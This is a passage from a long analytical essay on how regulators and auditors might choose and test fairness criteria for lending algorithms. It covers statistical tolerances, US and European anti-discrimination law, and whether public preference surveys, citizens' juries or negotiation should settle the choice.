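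Once the regulator has set a tolerance, it should publish the figure and keep it fixed until the next survey, so that lenders know what they have to meet. The auditor then has to allow only for the error in the measured gap. Suppose the tolerance is 10 points and the auditor finds that a system wrongly refuses 24% of the 500 good payers in group A and 16% of the 700 in group B. The gap is 8 points and its standard error is

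√(0.24 × 0.76 / 500 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 700) = 0.024, or 2.4 points.

The measured gap is within the tolerance, but the true gap could plausibly exceed it. If the lender has to prove compliance with 95% confidence, the measured gap must be below about 6 points, so this system fails. If the auditor has to prove a violation with the same confidence, the system fails only if the measured gap is above about 14 points, so it passes. The auditor could also report the result as inconclusive and ask for more records. With four times as many applicants, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points, and a lender with a measured gap of 8 points could just about prove compliance.

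If the regulator hasn't fixed the tolerance and the auditor uses the survey's estimate directly, the two errors combine. With a standard error of 1.5 points on the tolerance, the combined standard error is √(2.4² + 1.5²) = 2.8 points. The measured gap then has to be below about 5.4 points for the lender to prove compliance, or above about 14.6 for the auditor to prove a violation. More loan records would narrow this inconclusive range but not eliminate it, because the survey's uncertainty would remain.

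## What the law already fixes about audit criteria

A regulator can use a preference survey to choose a fairness criterion only where the law does not already specify one. Few laws name a fairness measure, and those few require a comparison of selection rates, as statistical parity does. None of the laws discussed here specifies whether to equalize error rates or precision. The law constrains a lender more tightly once an audit has found a gap, because using race or sex to close the gap is often discrimination in itself.

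### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical test comes from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover hiring tests and other ways of choosing staff. Under the guidelines, a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

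An employer with a low ratio can still use the procedure after validating it with evidence that it predicts or measures job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. Officials therefore use the 80% figure to decide when to ask for a justification rather than when to fail a system.

The figure is also flexible. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. Officials usually look at the whole hiring process first and examine the separate steps only if the overall result is unequal. A screening program that rejects too many women can therefore go unexamined if later interviews make up the difference.

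Because the rule uses a ratio, it is strict when few people are selected and lenient when most are. Selection rates of 2% and 3% fail, although they differ by only one percentage point. Rates of 80% and 98% pass, even though the first group is rejected ten times as often as the second.

The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency's July plan projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, though such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission went to the White House for review. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

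### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who screen candidates with automated tools to publish the same ratio. They may not use such a tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and reports it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

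If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This comparison can hide a gap among top candidates. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. The impact ratio at the median is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.70.

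The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to act on a low one. It also does not require error rates or precision. A city that wanted a pass mark or a second measure would have to choose it.

### Federal policy since April 2025

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Mourali and colleagues define disparate treatment as intentionally treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a practice has unequal effects on different groups, and the four-fifths rule is a test for it. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

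The order has changed the rules for the invented lender. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had contained an "effects test" since 1977, as the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deleted the test effective July 21, 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

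The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and car finance. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws are unaffected. Removing the effects test takes away a reason to audit the other loans, but it doesn't settle how to audit them, because the test never specified a measure of disparity.

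In employment the statute itself, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, still provides for disparate-impact claims, which proceed in three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

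*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. It reads disparate impact as only a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Under that reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and a worker's proposed alternative must be no worse in cost or effectiveness. The opinion still allows statistics as one kind of evidence of intent.

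Title VII doesn't cover loans, but the lender's figures show how hard the third step is to satisfy. The equal-error design makes more wrong decisions and more bad loans than the equal-precision design, so a lender could reject it as less effective, no matter how large a gap in false positive rates it would close.

The opinion is not law, and Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable for disparate impact. The National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce the statute. But the EEOC has decided to stop investigating such cases, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes. A company's risk of being sued now depends much more on the state it operates in.

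### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems. It defined that term as unlawful differential treatment or impact but named no statistical measure, so an auditor would have had to choose one.

The state repealed the act before it took effect. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the required impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The new law still requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers rights, when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless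 a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud. Article 10 requires their developers to examine training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Subject to safeguards, developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose. Under Article 13, a system's instructions must describe, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups.

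The Act does not specify which performance measure to use or how much it may differ between groups. A developer could report accuracy, false positive rates or precision by group and argue that any of these describes performance. European standards bodies are drafting technical standards on bias that may narrow the choice.

These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

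### Equality law in the EU and Britain

European equality law already applies to lenders, whether or not they use AI. Under the EU directive on racial equality, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 contains a similar test, which allows such a practice if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Neither text gives a formula for "particular disadvantage".

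Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that no single metric can replace this test. They point out that judges at the EU's Court of Justice decide which groups to compare, what counts as harm and how large a disparity has to be to count, and that these decisions vary from case to case. Some judgments rely on statistics and others on common sense. A developer who built one metric and threshold into a system would be settling in advance questions that the law leaves to a court.

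They nevertheless propose conditional demographic disparity as a common starting point for evidence. A disparity exists when a group makes up a larger share of the people refused than of the people accepted. The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as income. The measure is meant to inform a judge, who still decides whether the disparity is justified.

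*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) warns that fairness measures that treat past outcomes as the truth, such as equalized odds and predictive parity, can carry past inequality forward. A British or European regulator could still adopt either criterion for its audits, but a lender that passed the audit could lose in court.

### Measuring a gap and removing it

An auditor can lawfully test a lender against a fairness criterion even when the most direct way to enforce it, giving each race its own cutoff, would be unlawful. Comparing refusal rates by race does not change any loan decision, but separate cutoffs treat applicants differently because of their race.

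Since 1991, Title VII has barred US employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on the same grounds, and the CFPB's rule left that prohibition in place. In Europe, direct racial discrimination generally cannot be justified, apart from limited allowances for positive action.

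Suppose the lender's risk scores separate defaulters from good payers as well in group B as they did in the earlier example for group A. To produce the equal-error design, the lender must refuse people in group A when their risk of default exceeds 55%, and people in group B when it exceeds 35%. An applicant with a 45% risk would get the loan in group A but be refused in group B. If the groups are races or sexes, the refused applicant has a strong claim of disparate treatment.

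With a single cutoff of 50%, the lender would wrongly refuse 25% of good payers in A and 10% in B, and precision would be 75% in A and 70% in B. These results are much closer to the equal-precision design. The ban on separate cutoffs therefore favors predictive parity in practice, although no legislature has endorsed it. Making precision exactly equal would also require separate cutoffs, but they would be closer together.

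Lenders can narrow a gap without using group membership in decisions, for example by gathering better data on applicants or choosing different inputs. They can also move everyone's cutoff, but this can make decisions less accurate. In the lending example from Mourali and colleagues, lowering the cutoff for both groups reduced accuracy from 70% to 55%, three times the loss from lowering it for one group alone.

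Whether a lender may choose a neutral method because it narrows a racial gap is now in dispute. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held this unlawful because the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even a neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. That position is hard to reconcile with the third step of Title VII's disparate-impact test, which penalizes employers for refusing a less unequal alternative. *Ricci* also lets employers consider, before they give a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. By analogy, a lender takes less legal risk by comparing several models before launch than by changing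 cutoffs after an audit.

### A criterion chosen by decision

Public bodies sometimes just pick a measure. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, held a contest to predict which people on parole in Georgia would be arrested again. As Bansak and Paulson note, the gap in false positive rates was its only criterion of fairness. The agency combined it with accuracy in one formula:

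score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − gap in false positive rates between Black and white people)

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of arrest and the outcome, which is 1 for an arrest and 0 for no arrest. For the false positive rate, a predicted probability of at least 50% counted as a flag.

Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*, found that capping every prediction just below 50% worked as well as more sophisticated methods. The system then flags nobody, so both groups' false positive rates are zero. About 29% of people were rearrested in the first year. An entrant who predicted 29% for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.206 and a total score of 0.794. A more accurate model, with a Brier score of 0.19 and a five-point gap between those rates, would have a total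 score of 0.770.

The formula also set a trade-off rate that no one was asked about. For that second model, one point of gap counted about as much as a 0.009 rise in the Brier score. The cutoff and the formula therefore mattered as much to the decision as the choice of criterion.

### The decisions left open

The table shows the measures named above for each of the lender's two designs. The first measure comes from employment law and is only an illustration here.

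| Measure | Used in | Equal-precision design | Equal-error design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's approval rate divided by group B's | Four-fifths rule; Local Law 144 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Group A's share of refusals, against its share of approvals | Proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, before conditioning | 70% against 37% | 56% against 46% |
| Gap in false positive rates | National Institute of Justice contest | 21 points | 0 |
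| Gap in precision | None of these | 0 | 18 points |

The equal-error design meets the four-fifths threshold, unlike the equal-precision design. However, its ten-point gap in approvals is more than four times the gap's standard error, so officials could still treat it as adverse impact. The equal-error design looks better on the measures officials use, but it needs clearly different cutoffs for the two groups.

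Whether officials or survey respondents should make them, these decisions remain:

- whether to test error rates, precision or both, in addition to approval rates
- whether to express a gap as a ratio or a difference, and how large a gap to tolerate
- which groups and combinations of groups to compare, and how small a group can be before the auditor leaves it out
- which characteristics, such as income, the auditor should hold constant when comparing groups
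- at which cutoff to test a system that produces scores
- how much accuracy or profit a lender must give up before a less unequal system stops being a reasonable alternative
- whether a failed audit leads to publication, a demand for justification, a redesign or a ban

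## Whether public preferences may select the criterion

Even a flawless survey would show only what people prefer. A regulator who wants to act on the result needs a reason why those preferences should count. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of people prefer the lender's equal-precision design to its equal-error design. The regulator could use that figure in three ways:

- Preferences inform the choice. The regulator considers the 60% along with evidence of harm and the views of people refused loans, and may still adopt equalized odds.
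- Preferences constrain the choice. The regulator may not adopt a criterion that most people reject, or may do so only after publishing its reasons.
- Preferences decide the choice. The regulator adopts predictive parity because 60% of people prefer it.

Most arguments for asking the public justify letting preferences inform the choice. Far fewer justify letting them decide it.

### The case for asking

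Choosing between equal precision and equal error rates requires a value judgment. A statistician can count the good payers who would gain or lose a loan if the lender switched designs, but can't determine from statistical training whether that exchange is fair. Somebody makes that judgment anyway, often without announcing it, as the National Institute of Justice did when it wrote a trade-off rate into its contest formula. A survey at least makes the trade-off explicit.

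This argument shows that experts have no special authority to choose the criterion. It does not show that 2,000 members of an online panel have that authority, and an elected legislature has a better claim to it than they do.

A more practical argument is that designers who don't consult people overlook things. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for scheduling school start times in Boston that was meant to cut bus costs and improve racial equity. The proposed times put an extra burden on parents with children at different schools, especially lower-income parents with inflexible jobs. The tool failed for lack of support. Similarly, *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that everyday users can find harms that audits miss. However, a choice experiment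 would probably not have revealed the problem in Boston, because the researchers would have had to think of it before they could include it as an attribute.

### The precedent in health care

Public health insurers also have to weigh total benefit against its distribution, and they have used choice experiments as evidence for longer than AI auditors have. In *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, Meulman, Rotteveel and colleagues (2026) asked 614 Dutch adults which of two health programs basic insurance should cover. Each program would help 10,000 patients, half with higher incomes and half with lower incomes. The programs differed in the total years of healthy life gained, the increase in insurance premiums, whether they prevented or cured disease, and whether the two income groups shared the gain equally or 75% to 25% in favor of one group.

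People preferred programs that helped richer and poorer patients equally, even over programs that mainly helped poorer patients. Compared with an equal split, favoring poorer patients lowered a program's utility by 0.315, and favoring richer patients lowered it by 1.427. Each additional 10,000 healthy years raised it by 0.221. A program that mainly helped poorer patients therefore needed about 14,300 more healthy years (0.315 / 0.221 × 10,000) to be as attractive as an equal split. One that mainly helped richer patients needed about 64,700 more, which is an extrapolation because the programs never differed by more than 40,000 years.

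A latent class model revealed differences between respondents that the average hid. About 27% of respondents strongly opposed any unequal split. Another 29% opposed favoring richer patients but did not clearly mind favoring poorer ones. A further 24% cared most about the total gain, and 20% about keeping premiums low. The fit kept improving up to nine classes, but Meulman and colleagues chose four because they were easier to interpret.

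It is also unclear what respondents meant by equality, and only 57% of them found the choices clear. The richest fifth of Dutch people live 21.4 more years in good health than the poorest fifth, and equal gains would leave that gap unchanged. Producing equal gains might also require spending more on poorer patients. People who want equal health, equal gains or equal spending would all say they favor equality, but the survey offered only equal gains. A lending survey has the same difficulty, because equal precision, equal error rates and equal approval rates are all forms of equality.

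Meulman and colleagues suggest that policymakers use the survey results to inform decisions, but do not propose that the survey set policy. Dutch officials currently treat such trade-offs as a matter for wider public debate. Preferences have a more direct role in other parts of health policy. According to *Preferences as fairness judgments* (Rogowski and John, 2024), surveys can supply the weights that express how much an illness reduces the quality of a year of life, as well as equity weights, which count a health gain for more when it goes to people who are worse off. Officials use the resulting index to compare treatments, but they decide which index to use and how much to pay. Germany's health system rejects cost per unit of health as its only criterion.

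The health precedent therefore supports letting preferences inform the choice, or letting them set a number in a rule that an accountable body has adopted. Surveys are also easier to justify in health than in lending, because Dutch respondents pay the premiums and may one day need the treatment, whereas most people who answer a survey about a lender will never apply to it.

### Agreement instead of an average

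Rogowski and John argue that a person who says "Policy A would be better for me, but policy B is fairer" is judging which rule everyone should live under. They therefore reject the idea that a survey measures how much satisfaction a policy would produce. They draw on constitutional economics, a school associated with the economist James Buchanan, which distinguishes choosing rules from making choices within them. On this view, a rule is legitimate if the people subject to it could agree to it, whether or not it maximizes anything.

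A regulator should therefore use a survey to check its choice of criterion rather than to make that choice. Rogowski and John propose starting with a group that includes policymakers, experts, and the people who pay for and receive the service. The group discusses which criteria should count, sets weights for them, and states how far each weight could reasonably vary. Researchers then survey the population to find out whether a share fixed in advance, such as two-thirds, holds weights close to the group's. If the public disagrees, the group has to justify its weights.

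The earlier example in which 60% of people favor equal precision shows how this approach differs from averaging. The average trade-off rate in that example is 1.13 points of precision gap per point of false positive gap, but 60% of people have a rate of 0.37 and 40% a rate of about 2.3. If the group proposed a rate of 1.13, give or take 0.3, no one surveyed would agree. Rogowski and John make the same objection to averages in general, that they may describe a preference no one holds.

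Neither camp's own rate would pass a two-thirds test either. The method would correctly show that the public has not agreed, but the regulator would still have no criterion. Rogowski and John acknowledge that consent may be hard to obtain and that people in a weak position may consent to a bad arrangement because the alternative is worse. They also say the method still needs pilot studies.

### Popular and fair

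A moral view is not right just because most people hold it. The regulator needs a further premise to get from "60% prefer this criterion" to "auditors should use it". One candidate is the democratic premise that people are entitled to choose the rules they live under. Another is that many people's judgments are good evidence of what is fair.

The second premise has some mathematical support. If each person independently had a 55% chance of correctly judging which design is fairer, a majority of 1,001 people would be right about 99.9% of the time. But survey respondents do not judge independently, because they all read the same introduction and table. If the wording misleads them, a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Respondents may also lack a relevant fact. Tong and colleagues found that people's judgments of a gap depended on what they believed had caused it. In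 the lender example, it matters whether people in group A default more because they have less savings or because the lender charges them higher interest, but a survey that reports only the default rates leaves respondents to guess the cause.

One objection to the democratic premise is that majorities can choose rules that burden a minority. Suppose group A is 20% of the public, and everyone votes for the design that wrongly refuses fewer good payers in their own group. The equal-precision design wins by 80% to 20%, even though it wrongly refuses more of group A's good payers than the other design would.

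People are not usually that selfish. White respondents in Bansak and Paulson's survey gave somewhat more weight to errors against minorities than to errors against white people. But group membership still affects people's judgments. When Lima and colleagues asked about bail, racial minorities rated an algorithm that favored historically marginalized groups as highly as one that treated everyone alike, while members of the dominant racial group rated it as badly as one that favored the privileged. A sample that matched the population would mostly reflect the dominant group's opinion. Lima and colleagues attribute such divisions to disagreement about who, if anyone, is marginalized. Telling respondents about historical injustice did not change their opinions of these algorithms, so a better introduction to the survey may not produce agreement.

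The same experiments also found that people of every political leaning and identity condemned algorithms that favored the historically privileged. A regulator can use such a finding to rule out a criterion that every group rejects, without letting the majority choose among the rest.

### Answers from bystanders

Most respondents would be unaffected by the lender's errors. This is not a decisive objection, because legislators and jurors are usually bystanders too, and having no personal stake can help them judge impartially. But bystanders often don't know what happens to people after an error. Someone who has been wrongly refused a loan can explain whether they found another lender, borrowed at a higher rate or lost a home.

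Affected people do not all agree either. Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 parents and social workers about a system for screening reports of child abuse. The participants slightly preferred equalized odds overall, but agreed on little when they compared individual cases. The researchers also recorded the participants' reasons, which a regulator can examine even when the participants disagree.

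### Who writes the options

In a choice experiment, the researcher decides what people can choose. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, examine a similar limit in San Francisco, where families ranked public schools and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy as many of their preferences as possible. Families could rank as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, but a parent without a car could not realistically choose one across town. A council representing African American parents wanted good programs in their own neighborhoods, which they could not express by ranking existing schools. Schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had received their first choice. Robertson and Salehi say the system had created "only a facade of democracy", and in 2018 the school board voted to replace it.

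In lending surveys, respondents judge a rule for everyone instead of competing for places, so a lack of money or transport does not limit their answers in the same way. But the researcher still controls the options. A respondent may think the lender should collect better data, have a person review every refusal or stop using the program. Adding a "neither" option would record that the respondent rejects both rules, but not what they would do instead.

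A table of gaps can also leave out a type of complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about being treated worse than others, from complaints that do not depend on how anyone else is treated. The equal-error design removes the difference in false positive rates, but it wrongly refuses 27 more good payers in total, and those people may not care that the rates are equal.

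Robertson and Salehi think collecting preferences can still build trust when participants have roughly equal power and resources, and they suggest letting people comment on a system's rules as well as its results. For the lender, that would mean asking applicants which attributes the survey should include before anyone designs the choice tasks.

### Reasons and accountability

An applicant who would have repaid a loan but was refused one may ask the regulator why it allows the system that refused them. The regulator could accurately answer that 55% of respondents preferred the fairness criterion the system meets, but this gives no reason that the applicant could challenge. A larger survey would not supply one. The Moral Machine experiment, which *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* cites, collected nearly 40 million comparisons of dilemmas facing driverless cars,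 and none of them contains an argument. According to the same paper, participants may also reason from folk theories of how a system works.

Researchers can partly address this objection by asking respondents to explain their choices, as Meulman and colleagues did. But respondents still do not hear each other's reasons or have to answer for the outcome. Only a body with the power to adopt the criterion can answer for the outcome, so that body should have to give its own reasons.

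A company could also use a survey to avoid accountability. A lender that prefers the equal-precision design, which makes fewer bad loans, could run several surveys and publish the most convenient one without falsifying anything. In the first study by Mourali and colleagues, Democrats chose the more equal algorithm twice as often as Republicans. At the rates in that study, a panel of 50% Democrats, 20% independents and 30% Republicans would show 54% support for the more equal algorithm, and reversing the two parties' shares would lower support to 47%. Changing how the options are described could shift the result further. Registering one survey in advance and publishing its data would make this harder, but it would be safer to bar a company from commissioning the survey that sets its own audit criterion.

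### Whether fairness requires any of these criteria

All the arguments so far assume that equal precision and equal error rates are competing forms of fairness. Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness requires neither.

In the argument's imaginary case, each person receives a coin labeled with its exact chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. The results below assume that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

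| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labeled 0.75, 8 labeled 0.125 | 10 labeled 0.6, 10 labeled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

Although the base rates are equal, the algorithm violates statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity because room A contains clear cases and room B contains close calls. Hedden maintains that the algorithm treats nobody in either room unfairly because of their room. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. This argument rules out ten of the eleven criteria Hedden considers. It does not rule out calibration within groups, because a coin labeled 0.6 has the same chance of landing heads in either room.

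If this is right, a survey that asks people to choose between equal precision and equal error rates offers them two conditions that are not necessary for fairness. The auditor should instead check whether the risk scores are calibrated in both groups.

The argument would also change how auditors use the other criteria. Hedden allows that violating one may be evidence of unfairness, such as reliance on a proxy for race. An auditor could then treat a large gap as a reason to investigate rather than as a failure. How large a gap should trigger an investigation would depend on how often fair systems produce gaps of that size. That is mostly a statistical question, and public preferences would not help answer it.

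*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes the argument, made in reply to Hedden, that morally distinct types of predictions need different fairness constraints. Hedden concedes that races and genders, unlike the rooms, have histories of oppression and influence how people behave, but considers one counterexample enough to show that a criterion is not necessary. One counterexample is enough if the criterion is meant to apply to any two groups, but it does not refute a narrower claim, such as that error rates should be equal between groups when past discrimination helped make one group's applications harder to assess.

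Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their morally arbitrary traits. The disagreement over fairness criteria then becomes a disagreement over which features those are. If a person should receive a loan because they would repay it, good payers in both groups should face the same risk of refusal, which means equal false positive rates. If the loan should instead depend on the risk that a lender can estimate when the person applies, people with the same estimated risk should have the same prospects, which means a single cutoff. The public may well have views on which of these justifies a loan, and researchers could ask about that directly in a survey.

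Hedden's argument is about predictions, so a lender with calibrated scores still has to choose its cutoffs. Hedden accepts that separate cutoffs for different groups, or changes outside the algorithm such as reparations or tax reform, may be the right response to an unjust society. A legislature could therefore require smaller gaps in error rates as social policy, even if the gaps do not make the algorithm unfair. But such a policy can harm the people it is meant to help, as the statistician Sharad Goel argues in a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. The equal-error design grants loans to 50 more people in group A who will repay, and to 50 more who will default.

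### Juries, negotiation and legislation

A citizens' jury gives a small, varied group several days to hear evidence and discuss a question before they vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two five-day juries in England, each with 18 members chosen to resemble the population. Jurors questioned expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position, and three independent overseers checked the materials for bias. The jurors considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors chose each system.

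| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as a human expert | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Deciding how to deal with offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons explain much of the difference. In health care, they thought accuracy would save lives and that patients rarely ask how a diagnosis was made. In hiring and criminal justice, they wanted people to learn how to improve their prospects and humans to be able to detect bias. A regulator can apply such reasons to a use the juries never considered. The UK's data regulator, which helped to fund the juries, drew on the findings in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

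A jury cannot estimate a trade-off rate for the country. Even if the 36 jurors were a random sample, the margin of error on a percentage would be about 16 points. The two juries heard the same evidence about hiring, yet 14 of 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle system, while those in Manchester split evenly among all three. The choice of witnesses may also have influenced the votes. Witnesses for the health scenarios included people close to the patients' side, such as someone waiting for a kidney, while those for the other two scenarios were recruiters and criminal justice experts. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports survey results on the same trade-off. Its overall finding matches the juries' votes on health care but not on criminal justice.

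Negotiation requires more than a jury's vote because participants have to settle on one answer. In *EARN Fairness*, people without AI expertise ranked fairness criteria for a credit-rating system. The researchers then formed three teams of people who disagreed and asked each team for a unanimous choice. One team narrowed the options by majority vote. In another, members explained their preferences in turn, but nobody changed their mind and a vote ended in deadlock. In the third, two members dominated the debate.

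All three teams eventually combined counterfactual fairness with conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates among people who are alike in relevant respects such as employment. One team added a rule that similar people should receive similar results. If the researchers had instead awarded three points for each first choice, two for each second and one for each third, conditional statistical parity would have won with 36 points. Counterfactual fairness would have come third with 21, behind the similarity rule with 23, so a points system would have dropped a criterion that all three teams kept when they negotiated.

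A combination is useful only if a real system can satisfy it, and the teams did not have to show that one could. The negotiations also did not settle the lender's dilemma, because no team chose equalized odds or the version of predictive parity on offer. Negotiation is hard to extend to thousands of people. *EARN Fairness* suggests using representatives, but this leaves open who would choose them.

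Legislatures and regulators, unlike juries, negotiating teams and surveys, have the authority to impose a criterion on a lender that dislikes it. Voters can remove legislators, and courts can review what regulators do. But legislatures and regulators seldom address the question in enough detail, as shown by how few laws name a fairness measure. They are also open to lobbying, and lenders can afford more of it than refused applicants can. A published survey makes it harder for a regulator to pretend that the public shares a lobbyist's view.

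These methods work best together. People who have been refused loans can help write the options, and a jury can examine the reasons for each. A survey can then measure how widely the public shares the jury's conclusion, before a regulator makes and defends the decision.

### When an estimate may carry weight

A survey of modest quality can inform the regulator if the regulator knows its defects, but letting a survey's estimate constrain the choice of fairness criterion requires much more.

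The sample has to represent the people who will live under the rule and include enough people from each affected group to report each group's views separately. A majority of the whole population should not be enough by itself to adopt a criterion. If most people accept a criterion but most good payers in group A reject it, the regulator should have to answer their objection first. This need not give group A a veto. Good payers in group B may object just as strongly to the alternative, and letting either group block a criterion could leave the auditor with none.

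The regulator also has to decide what rights people have before it asks about their preferences. It must exclude options that break the law, and it may set further limits. If it set those limits after seeing the survey, it could reject any result it disliked. Suppose it rules that no lender may refuse more than a quarter of the good payers in any group. The equal-precision design refuses 30% of the good payers in group A, so it fails however popular it is. If the limit were a third, both designs would pass, and preferences could help to choose between them.

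A public body with legal authority over the criterion should commission the survey and make the final decision. Before collecting answers, it should publish the questions, the method for combining the answers, and the result that would lead it to change its proposal. It should then explain its decision in terms that make sense to someone who has never heard of the survey.

Under these conditions, preferences could reasonably decide a limited set of choices. If the regulator has good reasons to equalize false positive rates and considers any tolerance between five and eight points defensible, it still has to pick a number, and the median person's preferred tolerance is a better basis than the regulator's own taste. The choice between equal error rates and equal precision is different, because each option imposes serious losses on identifiable people, who are owed a reason.

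Finally, applicants should be able to contest a refusal even when the system has passed its audit, since meeting a criterion about groups does not show that any one decision was right. Affected groups should be able to challenge the choice of criterion, and the regulator should have to give them a reason beyond its popularity. Lenders should be able to dispute the measurements. The regulator should also set a date for reconsidering the criterion, and reconsider it sooner if base rates change or a better system makes the old trade-off unnecessary.
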